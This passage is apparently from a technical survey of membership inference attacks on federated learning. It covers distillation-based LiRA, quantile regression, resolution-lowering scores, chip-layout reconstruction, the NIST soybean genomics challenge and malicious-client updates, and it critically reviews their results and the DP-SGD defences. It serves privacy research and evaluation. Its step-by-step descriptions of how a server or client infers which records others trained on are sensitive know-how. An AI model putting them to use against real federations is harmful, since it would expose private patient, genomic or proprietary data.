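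The first round favours the attacker, because by then a client has made 20 passes over its own data and learned nothing from the other clients. On CIFAR-10, models trained only locally had a test accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 71.3% after federated training with DS-FL, so the targets were probably very overfitted. In later rounds distillation-based LiRA weakened and then levelled off, while Co-op LiRA stayed about as strong. The weakening doesn't help clients much, because a server can keep the predictions from the first round.

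More local training also increased the TPR, from 8.1% with two passes per round to 15.4% with six, in a separate test under DS-FL. Doubling the public dataset to 10,000 records had less effect, raising the TPR from 29.3% to 32.0%. Reviewers for the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, which published the paper, reproduced results with the code that Shi and colleagues released.

### Label skew and unrelated public images

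The next table shows the results of distillation-based LiRA against DS-FL clients with CIFAR-10 images. The public dataset contained either other CIFAR-10 images or images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

| Dirichlet parameter | TPR at 1% FPR: CIFAR-10 public | TPR at 1% FPR: CIFAR-100 public | TPR at 0.1% FPR: CIFAR-10 public | TPR at 0.1% FPR: CIFAR-100 public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
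| 10 | 35.76% | 34.61% | 19.42% | 10.92% |
| 1 | 29.28% | 25.94% | 11.29% | 2.40% |
| 0.1 | 12.89% | 11.34% | 3.74% | 0.51% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the attack is robust to differences between public and private data. The results support this at an FPR of 1%. At 0.1%, however, using unrelated public images reduces the TPR by almost half at the mildest skew and by more than four fifths at the strongest. The AUCs hardly change (0.902 and 0.901 at a parameter of 10). Students trained on CIFAR-100 images seem to learn the target's general behaviour well enough, but they misjudge some individual CIFAR-10 images, and a few such errors are enough to sharply lower the TPR at a strict threshold.

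A theoretical result points the same way. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, studied a server that copies a client's model from its predictions. If a share $a$ of the public data comes from the private data's distribution, a copy's error rates on public and private data satisfy

$$|\epsilon_{\text{public}} - \epsilon_{\text{private}}| \le (1-a)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda\right),$$

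where $d$ measures how far the two original distributions differ and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single model for both. The bound is zero when all the public data resemble the private data and loosest when none do. It concerns how often the copy is wrong, not how confident it is on particular records, so it does not bound the error in LiRA's baseline.

Wan and colleagues also assume that the server cannot choose the public data. Under that restriction, neither LiRA attack could query a record directly unless it was already in the public dataset.

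### Training with noise

Shi and colleagues tested one defence, DP-SGD, in detail. DP-SGD limits each record's influence on the gradient and adds random noise. They ran Co-op LiRA in the second round of DS-FL on CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet parameter of 10.

| Noise multiplier | Privacy parameter ε | Model accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR | Error in estimated label proportions (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 59.1% | 15.76% | 0.03 |
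| 0.1 | over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.86% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | over 5,000 | 41.3% | 2.11% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.54% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.29% | 0.10 |

The smallest amount of noise removed most of the attack's success but lowered the model's accuracy by ten points. With the largest amount, the attack was close to guessing, but the model was right only about a fifth of the time. Even an ε of 231 gives no useful formal guarantee, so a stronger attack might still find more members. Any amount of noise also worsened the label estimates, pushing their error above the roughly 0.05 expected from guessing equal shares for all classes.

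### Does the architecture matter?

The server in this threat model cannot see the target client's architecture, but Shi and colleagues gave the students and all clients the same architecture for each dataset. They justified this by saying that differences between clients' architectures do not affect their method. The steps of the attack don't depend on the architecture, but the experiments do not show how well the attack works when the target's architecture is unknown.

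Wan and colleagues' experiments have the same gap. Their server supposedly doesn't know the client's architecture either, but for the main result they gave the client's model and the copy the same small convolutional design. The clients' data also came from one distribution.

Galichin, Pautov and colleagues (2024) test this properly in *GLiRA*, although on single models. They ran offline LiRA with 128 shadow models, either trained in the ordinary way or distilled from the target. The target was a ResNet-34, and the shadow models were either also ResNet-34s or VGG16s, which are convolutional networks from another family. The attacker's data came from the same distribution as the target's training data. The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%, and the distilled models in it were trained to match the target's logits.

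| Shadow models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same architecture | 2.30% | 9.13% | 3.18% |
| Ordinary, different architecture | 3.18% | 6.62% | 3.89% |
| Distilled, same architecture | 6.14% | 17.62% | 5.02% |
| Distilled, different architecture | 4.66% | 14.65% | 4.93% |

Using the wrong architecture weakened the distilled attack on all three datasets, by up to a quarter. Architecture still mattered less than distillation, since distilled models with the wrong architecture beat ordinary models with the right one every time. The attack might weaken more if the attacker used convolutional students against a transformer, but Galichin and colleagues did not test that.

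They also found that ordinary LiRA became notably weaker when its shadow models trained on 75,000 records and the target on 50,000, but the distilled attack barely changed. Distillation may therefore also help when the server does not know how much data a client has. An attacker who receives only probabilities can estimate the logits by assuming that they sum to zero, which makes each logit the logarithm of its class's probability minus the average of these logarithms over all classes. In their tests, using these estimates instead of the true logits made no significant difference to the attack. Shi and colleagues attributed the weaker results under Cronus (7.20% at an FPR of 1% and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, compared with 12.89% under DS-FL) to the use of probabilities. A server might avoid much of that loss by estimating the logits in this way.

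Mixed architectures are probably a greater problem for Co-op LiRA, because the server can't change the other clients' architectures. But it can try several architectures for its own students and keep the one that best reproduces the target's predictions on held-out public records.

### Imitating members as well as non-members

Ordinary students provide only "out" scores. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describes an attack that also estimates "in" scores. It has four steps:

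1. **Warm up.** The attacker trains a model on labelled auxiliary data in the ordinary way.
2. **Imitate the target.** Training continues on the same data, but the model now learns to match the target's log probabilities. The loss gives extra weight to the correct class and the most likely wrong one. With ten classes, each of these two has a weight of 0.26 and every other class 0.06. The result is an "out" model.
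3. **Build an "in" model.** The attacker picks the 100 auxiliary records in each class on which the target has the lowest loss. Starting again from the warmed-up model, the attacker trains on these records with their true labels.
4. **Compare distances.** The target's score $s$ on the record is compared with the average "out" score for that record and the average "in" score of the selected records from its class:

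$$\Lambda = (s - \bar s_{\text{out}})^2 - (s - \bar s_{\text{in}})^2.$$

If the target's score is 5, the "out" average is 3 and the "in" average is 6, $\Lambda$ is $4 - 1 = 3$. A positive value means the target's score is closer to the "in" average.

At an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, this attack identified 3.42% of members with ten models of each kind. Offline LiRA with 256 shadow models identified 0.94%, and Galichin and colleagues' attack identified 0.90%. The last figure is surprising because Galichin and colleagues had found that distillation more than doubled LiRA's TPR on the same dataset. The new comparison used default settings for the older attacks, which may explain part of the discrepancy. When the researchers changed only how they trained the models in their own attack, it identified 2.46% of members with ordinary distillation and 1.46% with ordinary shadow training.

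They also measured directly how well the models predicted the target's scores. For each CIFAR-100 record, they took the distance between the target's score and the models' average, in standard deviations. If the models behaved like the target, these distances would have a standard deviation of 1. For non-members it was 0.94 with imitative models and 2.50 with shadow models, even though the shadow models' data matched the target's. If the distances followed a bell curve, a threshold meant to flag 1% of non-members would flag about 0.5% with the imitative models and 15% with the shadow models.

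The paper tests mismatches in architecture and in data. On CIFAR-100, with four convolutional architectures, the attack worked best when the architectures matched and was only slightly weaker when they differed. It was clearly weaker when the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the imitative models on ImageNet photographs, especially at an FPR of 0.1%. Galichin and colleagues found a similar loss for their distilled models under the same shift, so imitating the target's outputs helps less when the attacker can observe them only on images from a different distribution.

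DP-SGD was effective here too, but it again greatly reduced accuracy. Limiting each record's influence, without adding noise, lowered the TPR on CIFAR-10 from 3.42% to 1.57% and the model's accuracy from 90.4% to 81.5%. With a noise multiplier of 0.2, the TPR fell to 0.32% and accuracy to 49.8%.

None of these experiments involved a federation or label skew, and the "in" models could work less well under those conditions. They start from the warmed-up model, which has not yet learned from the target's predictions. If the auxiliary data are balanced and the client's data are mostly cats, the "out" models will inherit the client's bias towards cats but the "in" models will not. The attack also needs labels, which the public data in federated distillation may lack.

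### Why label skew weakens this attack but strengthens FedMIA

When Zhu and colleagues increased label skew to a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the share of members that FedMIA-II found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 67% to 98%. For distillation-based LiRA, the share fell from 19% at a parameter of 10 to 4% at 0.1. The choice of reference may explain part of this contrast, but neither paper tests this.

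Suppose a client holds mostly cat images, and its model scores cat images 2 higher and ship images 2 lower than other clients' models do, whether or not it trained on them. Training on a record adds 1 to that record's score. Suppose also that student models inherit all of this bias and none of the memorisation.

| Record | Target's score minus other clients' | Target's score minus its students' |
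|---|---|---|
| Cat, member | 3 | 1 |
| Cat, non-member | 2 | 0 |
| Ship, non-member | −2 | 0 |

If most non-members are ships, using other clients as the reference separates members from non-members by 5, but 4 of that comes from the label. Using student models trained on the target client's outputs as the reference cancels the label signal and leaves a gap of 1. If all the non-members are cats, the gap is 1 with either reference.

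FedMIA's test favoured the label signal, because most of its non-members came from other clients' training data. On the same federations, an attack that used only the target's raw loss also became much stronger with skew. This fits the explanation, since the raw loss contains the label signal too.

Shi and colleagues took their non-members from the test set but don't say whether they matched the classes to each client's. If they didn't, an attacker could have done well using labels alone. For a client whose records all come from two of ten classes, guessing "member" for those two classes gives an AUC of 0.90 against balanced non-members. Distillation-based LiRA had an AUC of only 0.68 at a parameter of 0.1 under DS-FL. So either the non-members had similar classes to the members, or the students removed a signal that would have helped the attacker. That signal would have revealed the kind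 of data the client had rather than which individual records it trained on.

Cancelling the label signal explains why the attack does not get stronger with skew, but not why it gets weaker. Part of the fall may be a real drop in leakage on the client's common classes. The students may also copy the client's model less accurately on those classes. If the public data are balanced and the client's members belong to two classes, only about a fifth of the public records show how its model behaves on them.

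The reference also cannot explain the whole rise in FedMIA's results, since an attack using labels alone could not find 98% of members at so low an FPR. FedMIA also averaged over 300 rounds, while Shi and colleagues scored a single round, and the two studies used different datasets and networks. These factors could be separated by running Co-op LiRA without its similarity limit and distillation-based LiRA on the same skewed clients. If the explanation is right, Co-op LiRA should have a large advantage when the non-members come from other classes and lose most of it when they come from the target client's own classes.

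## Attacks that train no shadow models

Distillation can give the attacker a baseline suited to a single client, but it still requires training dozens of models. Attacks that train no shadow models must still separate the effect of training from everything else that affects a score. FedMIA does this with other clients' models. The attacks below use known non-members, altered copies of the record, public drawings, one client's membership list or interference with training, and most of them reintroduce an assumption about how similar the clients are.

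### Predicting the threshold from known non-members

Bertran and colleagues proposed replacing the shadow models with a single regression model. The attacker collects labelled records that the target model did not train on and scores each one by taking the target's logit for the correct class minus its highest other logit. The regression model learns to predict, from a record alone, a threshold that only a small share $\alpha$ of similar non-members would score above. The attacker flags a new record as a member if its score is above the predicted threshold.

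This is quantile regression. For a threshold $q$ and a score $s$, training minimises the pinball loss:

$$L(q, s) = \max\{\alpha\,(q - s),\ (1-\alpha)(s - q)\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the loss is 0.01 when the threshold is 1 above the score and 0.99 when it is 1 below. The average loss is lowest when exactly 1% of the scores lie above the threshold.

All the scores come from the target itself, so the attacker needs to know nothing about its architecture or training. Bertran and colleagues used the same type of regression model, a ConvNeXt, against ResNets of four depths. They reported precisions, which imply the following TPRs at an FPR of 0.1% against a ResNet-50 if members and non-members are equally common:

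| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LiRA, eight shadow models | 1.5% | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| Quantile regression | 0.2% | 0.6% | 27.7% |

Quantile regression was by far the best attack on ImageNet but barely useful on CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the 25,000 non-members available on the CIFAR datasets were too few to learn from. Eight shadow models are also few for LiRA, though ImageNet models take a lot of compute to train.

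The attack does not need the assumptions about architecture and training procedure, but it still needs the assumption about data. Bertran and colleagues prove that the best regression model gives the intended FPR on the population that supplied its non-members. If the model is flexible enough, this also holds within groups that it can identify from the record.

The result for groups matters for label skew because an attack that flags 1% of non-members in every class also flags 1% of any mixture of classes. The attacker's non-members therefore have to cover the client's classes, but the class proportions can differ. Feature skew is harder to handle. If the target hospital has a grainy scanner and the attacker has no images from it, the regression model has to extrapolate to predict the target model's scores on such images, and the proof no longer applies.

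Representative non-members may also be scarce. Bertran and colleagues note that a random sample of the population is enough if the target trained on only a small fraction of that population. But a hospital may have trained on nearly all its patients, so the attacker would have to find patients who arrived later. The experiments used single models and drew non-members from the same dataset as the members, so they did not test either difficulty.

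### Lowering an image's resolution

*Res-MIA* needs no auxiliary records to compute its score. It compares the target model's confidence on an image with its confidence on coarser versions of it. The idea is that a model's confidence on its training images depends partly on fine details it has memorised, so confidence should fall faster on members than on non-members as those details disappear.

The attacker repeatedly averages neighbouring pixels, then enlarges the result to the original size by repeating pixels. Five halvings reduce a CIFAR-10 image from 32 × 32 pixels to a single colour. If $f_0$ is the target's confidence in its original prediction and $f_5$ its confidence in the same class at the end, the score is

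$$S = \frac{f_0 - f_5}{5}.$$

A fall from 0.98 to 0.13 gives 0.17, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 gives 0.12, so the first image looks more like a member.

The target was a ResNet-18 that ten clients had trained on equal, random shares of CIFAR-10. The test used 1,000 members and 1,000 images from the test set:

| Attack | AUC | Accuracy | FPR when the attack finds 80% of members |
|---|---|---|---|
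| Low loss | 0.75 | 69% | 38% |
| Low entropy (predictions concentrated on few classes) | 0.68 | 64% | 45% |
| Lowered resolution | 0.88 | 81% | 19% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the formula. Its intermediate steps cancel out, leaving only the first confidence minus the last. The last image is a uniform patch of colour, so a model's confidence on it should depend very little on whether the model trained on the original photograph. Subtracting that confidence should therefore add little information about membership.

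Another result raises the same doubt. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.72 when the images were enlarged by smooth interpolation instead of by repeating pixels. But both methods turn a single pixel into the same uniform patch, so the scores should have been almost identical. The experiments may have used a different score from the one described, or stopped at a higher resolution than the description suggests.

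Even if the AUC holds up, the attack assumes that non-members respond similarly to blurring. The model will lose confidence quickly on some blurred non-members because their class depends on fine texture, such as a skin condition or a faint fracture. A client with many such images could produce false positives. An even split of CIFAR-10 can't reveal this problem, and the published metrics don't include the TPR at a low FPR. The attack also uses only the final shared model, so it can't identify which client held a record.

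### Public chip layouts in place of auxiliary data

To check computer chips for tampering, companies photograph the chips' layers with electron microscopes and train models to mark the circuit in each image. The images are trade secrets, so an attacker is unlikely to have similar ones. The attack in *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (Lee, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses layouts from standard cell libraries, which are drawings of common building blocks such as logic gates.

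The attack infers what kind of images a client holds, for example metal or diffusion layers. It works as follows:

1. The attacker intercepts the client's update and estimates the gradient from the change in parameters.
2. Starting from random noise, the attacker adjusts an image until it would produce a similar gradient when paired with a chosen layout as its label. The attacker does this once with metal layouts and once with diffusion layouts.
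3. The attacker converts each reconstructed image to black and white and measures its overlap with the layout that guided it.
4. Layouts with above-average overlap count as members.

The experiment had two clients, each with 50 synthetic microscope images, who trained a U-Net (a standard network for marking regions in images) for 200 rounds. Lee and colleagues also tried an extra term in step 2 that penalises images for merely fitting the guiding layout. They tested the attack on different layers and on two manufacturing processes, 32 and 90 nanometres:

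| Client's images | Alternative offered | AUC without the extra term | AUC with the extra term (weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | Diffusion | 0.887 | 0.975 |
| Diffusion | Metal | 0.980 | 0.923 |
| Diffusion, 32 nm | Diffusion, 90 nm | 0.669 | 0.992 |
| Diffusion, 90 nm | Diffusion, 32 nm | 0.807 | 0.710 |

The extra term helps with two kinds of data and hurts with the other two. An attacker would need to know which kind the client holds to choose the best setting, but that is what the attack is meant to find out.

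The overlaps are informative only when compared with each other. Without the extra term, metal layouts had an average overlap of 0.723 when the client held metal images and 0.713 when it held diffusion images, so the metal score alone barely distinguishes the two cases. Diffusion layouts averaged 0.588 when the client held metal images and 0.820 when it held diffusion images, and this difference makes the attack work. Because the threshold is the average of all the scores, some layouts always count as members, even if the client holds neither kind of image. In the reported tests, the client always held one of the two kinds.

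Lee and colleagues call this membership inference, but it does not identify individual records. It is closer to property inference, which Salem, Cherubin and colleagues distinguish from membership inference. The leak can still be serious for a chip maker, because knowing the layer or process makes a product easier to reverse-engineer.

The attacker doesn't need private images, but does need layouts that resemble the client's circuits. The experiment favoured the attacker, because the synthetic images seem to have come from the same educational cell libraries as the layouts. A manufacturer with its own unpublished library would be a harder target. The attacker also needs the model and one client's separate update. In a federation of two, each client can work out the other's update from the average, but in a larger one, usually only the server or an eavesdropper can obtain a single client's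 update. Lee and colleagues did not compare the attack with any other.

### Learning from one client's known members

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited the public to attack models trained on genetic data. It wanted to learn how differential privacy, heterogeneity and genomic data interact when the server is untrusted (NIST, 2025). *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first in two of the three privacy settings.

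Four clients trained convolutional networks to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. According to NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), the organisers grouped plants by genetic similarity to give each client a slightly different population, and client datasets ranged from about 50 to 200 records.

The attacker was the server, but it could only query each client's model for predictions. It also had the help of Client 4, whose members it knew. For every client, it received some "relevant" records, which might or might not be members, and 20 to 83 "external" records that no client had trained on. It had to assign each of 73 further records to the right client or to none.

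De Carvalho Bertoli judged these auxiliary records too few for shadow models and combined several weak signals instead:

1. Seven ordinary classifiers, including a random forest and a neural network, learn to separate relevant from external records using the target's predictions and the true label. This treats all relevant records as members, although 10 of Client 4's 23 were not.
2. A second classifier takes the seven outputs and the target's loss, and learns from Client 4's true membership list how to combine them.
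3. For each other client, the attacker adjusts the second classifier using that client's external records.
4. A record goes to the client with the highest score if the score is high enough, both in absolute terms and compared with the other clients.

The method assumes that different clients' models behave similarly on members. Step 3 corrects for differences in how the models behave on non-members, but the attacker's only confirmed members come from Client 4. That client had the fewest auxiliary records, so it probably had the least training data, and its model may have been unusually overfitted.

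The table shows accuracy on the 73 records and TPRs for Client 4 alone. Random assignment has an accuracy of about 26%. The last column is a simplified LiRA without shadow models. It estimates one distribution of non-member losses from external records, so it has no baseline for individual records.

| Privacy setting | Ensemble: accuracy | Best baseline: accuracy | Ensemble: TPR at up to 1% FPR | Simplified LiRA: TPR at up to 1% FPR |
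|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53.4% | 30.1% | 46% | 92% |
| ε = 200 | 38.4% | 28.8% | 31% | 0% |
| ε = 10 | 24.7% | 27.4% | 0% | 0% |

Without noise, the ensemble was clearly better than the baselines. At ε = 200, its lead of seven records could be due to chance. The Client 4 results come from 13 members and 103 non-members, so 31% of members is four plants. The second classifier's cross-validation accuracy on Client 4 was 90.8%, only two percentage points above the 88.8% it would get by labelling every record a non-member.

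The fall from 53% to 38% can't be attributed to noise alone, because the models trained without noise also used a different optimiser and a different way of normalising data between layers. The two noisy settings, ε = 200 and ε = 10, used the same design, so comparing them better isolates the effect of noise.

Noise also made the models less accurate. In a separate simulation with evenly divided data, accuracy at predicting seed colour was around 93% without noise, 80% to 85% at ε = 200, and 16% to 47% at ε = 10. At the strongest noise setting, the attack may have failed largely because the models had learned so little.

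NIST's results conflict with the steady decline in de Carvalho Bertoli's. The most successful membership attacks were about equally successful at ε = 10, at ε = 200 and without noise, and the best attack on the most vulnerable client had a success rate of 80%. While preparing the exercise, the organisers also found that some models remained vulnerable at noise levels well above those that made them useless. An average over all clients could hide one that stays vulnerable, but without results for each client and privacy setting, it isn't clear whether this explains the difference.

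### What attacks on fixed models can show

In most of the studies described so far, the same researchers trained the target, chose the non-members and designed the attack. In the NIST exercise, every team attacked the same models, and the organisers withheld the answers for every client except Client 4. Differences between entries therefore reflect the attacks and chance, rather than easier targets or different non-members. The teams also had to choose their thresholds without the withheld answers, which can expose errors that an adjusted TPR at low FPR conceals.

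The blind test left some room for luck and judgement. Under the rules in NIST's *Submit*, teams could enter three attempts before each leaderboard update, and only the best counted. With 73 records, the best of several random attempts will often beat 26%. De Carvalho Bertoli's original entry also settled conflicting assignments by eye, which the paper later replaced with the fixed rule in step 4.

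Low scores also need careful interpretation. Mitchell (2025), in *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, reported partway through the exercise that most teams had re-identified 20% to 30% of records, even with differential privacy. Random assignment scores about 26%, so those teams may have found no leakage. The ensemble found much more leakage in the models trained without noise, so a low score doesn't show that a model is safe.

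The exercise also did not distinguish between attacks that recognised a training record and attacks that recognised only the population it came from. One team described by Mitchell expected soybeans from the same region to have similar genomes and trained classifiers on that basis. Because the organisers had grouped the plants genetically, such a classifier might assign a plant to the right client without detecting whether the client's model had trained on it. De Carvalho Bertoli's ensemble used only model outputs and labels, but these can also reflect a plant's population.

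Researchers can't determine what caused a result from fixed models alone. The organisers would have had to retrain the same clients on more and less similar data to measure the effect of heterogeneity, and train several federations per privacy setting to measure how much an attack depended on chance. The teams also had access only to predictions, whereas a real server in federated averaging could run FedMIA. NIST has since released its code and the soybean data, so other researchers can run these experiments.

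### Interfering with training

An attacker who takes part in training can also change the model to make membership easier to detect, as Nasr and colleagues' active attackers did. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied malicious clients in *Find a Scapegoat* that send manipulated updates while trying to look like ordinary participants. The attacker then observes how the shared model responds on the records in question, and uses that response instead of a baseline from other models.

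Mo and colleagues compared evenly distributed data with a moderate label skew. These are attack accuracies under plain federated averaging:

| Dataset | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| STL10 (photographs) | 90.0% | 81.7% |
| Texas hospital records | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 93.3% | 95.3% |

They conclude that consistent data help the attacker, but only the results on the two photograph datasets support this. The figures are also optimistic, because each comes from the attack's most accurate round, and a real attacker wouldn't know which round that was. The attack weakened as the number of honest clients grew, because the single malicious client's share of the average shrank.

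### Which requirements remain

An attack that trains no shadow models doesn't have to imitate the target's training. Four of the five attacks still use auxiliary records or drawings. The fifth uses neither, and its results are the hardest to explain.

| Attack | Auxiliary data | Access | Architecture knowledge | Tested on non-IID clients | Tested on different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
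| Quantile regression | Labelled non-members like the target's data | Predictions | None | No, single models only | Yes, ConvNeXt against ResNets |
| Lowered resolution | None for the score | Predictions of the shared model | None | No, even split | No, ResNet-18 only |
| Chip layouts | Layouts like the client's circuits | The model and one client's update | Full | Not reported | No, U-Net only |
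| Genomics ensemble | Candidate records, non-members and one client's membership list | Predictions of each client's model | None | Yes, different populations and sizes | No, one basic design |
| Manipulated updates | Labelled records | Control of at least one client | Full, as a participant | Yes, label skew | No, clients share one model |

None of these tests involved a federation whose clients train different architectures. Quantile regression looks best suited to such a federation, because it learns directly from a client's predictions and needs nothing else from the client. But it would need many representative non-members for each client. It performed poorly with 25,000 images on CIFAR-10, and the NIST exercise supplied at most 83 external records per client.
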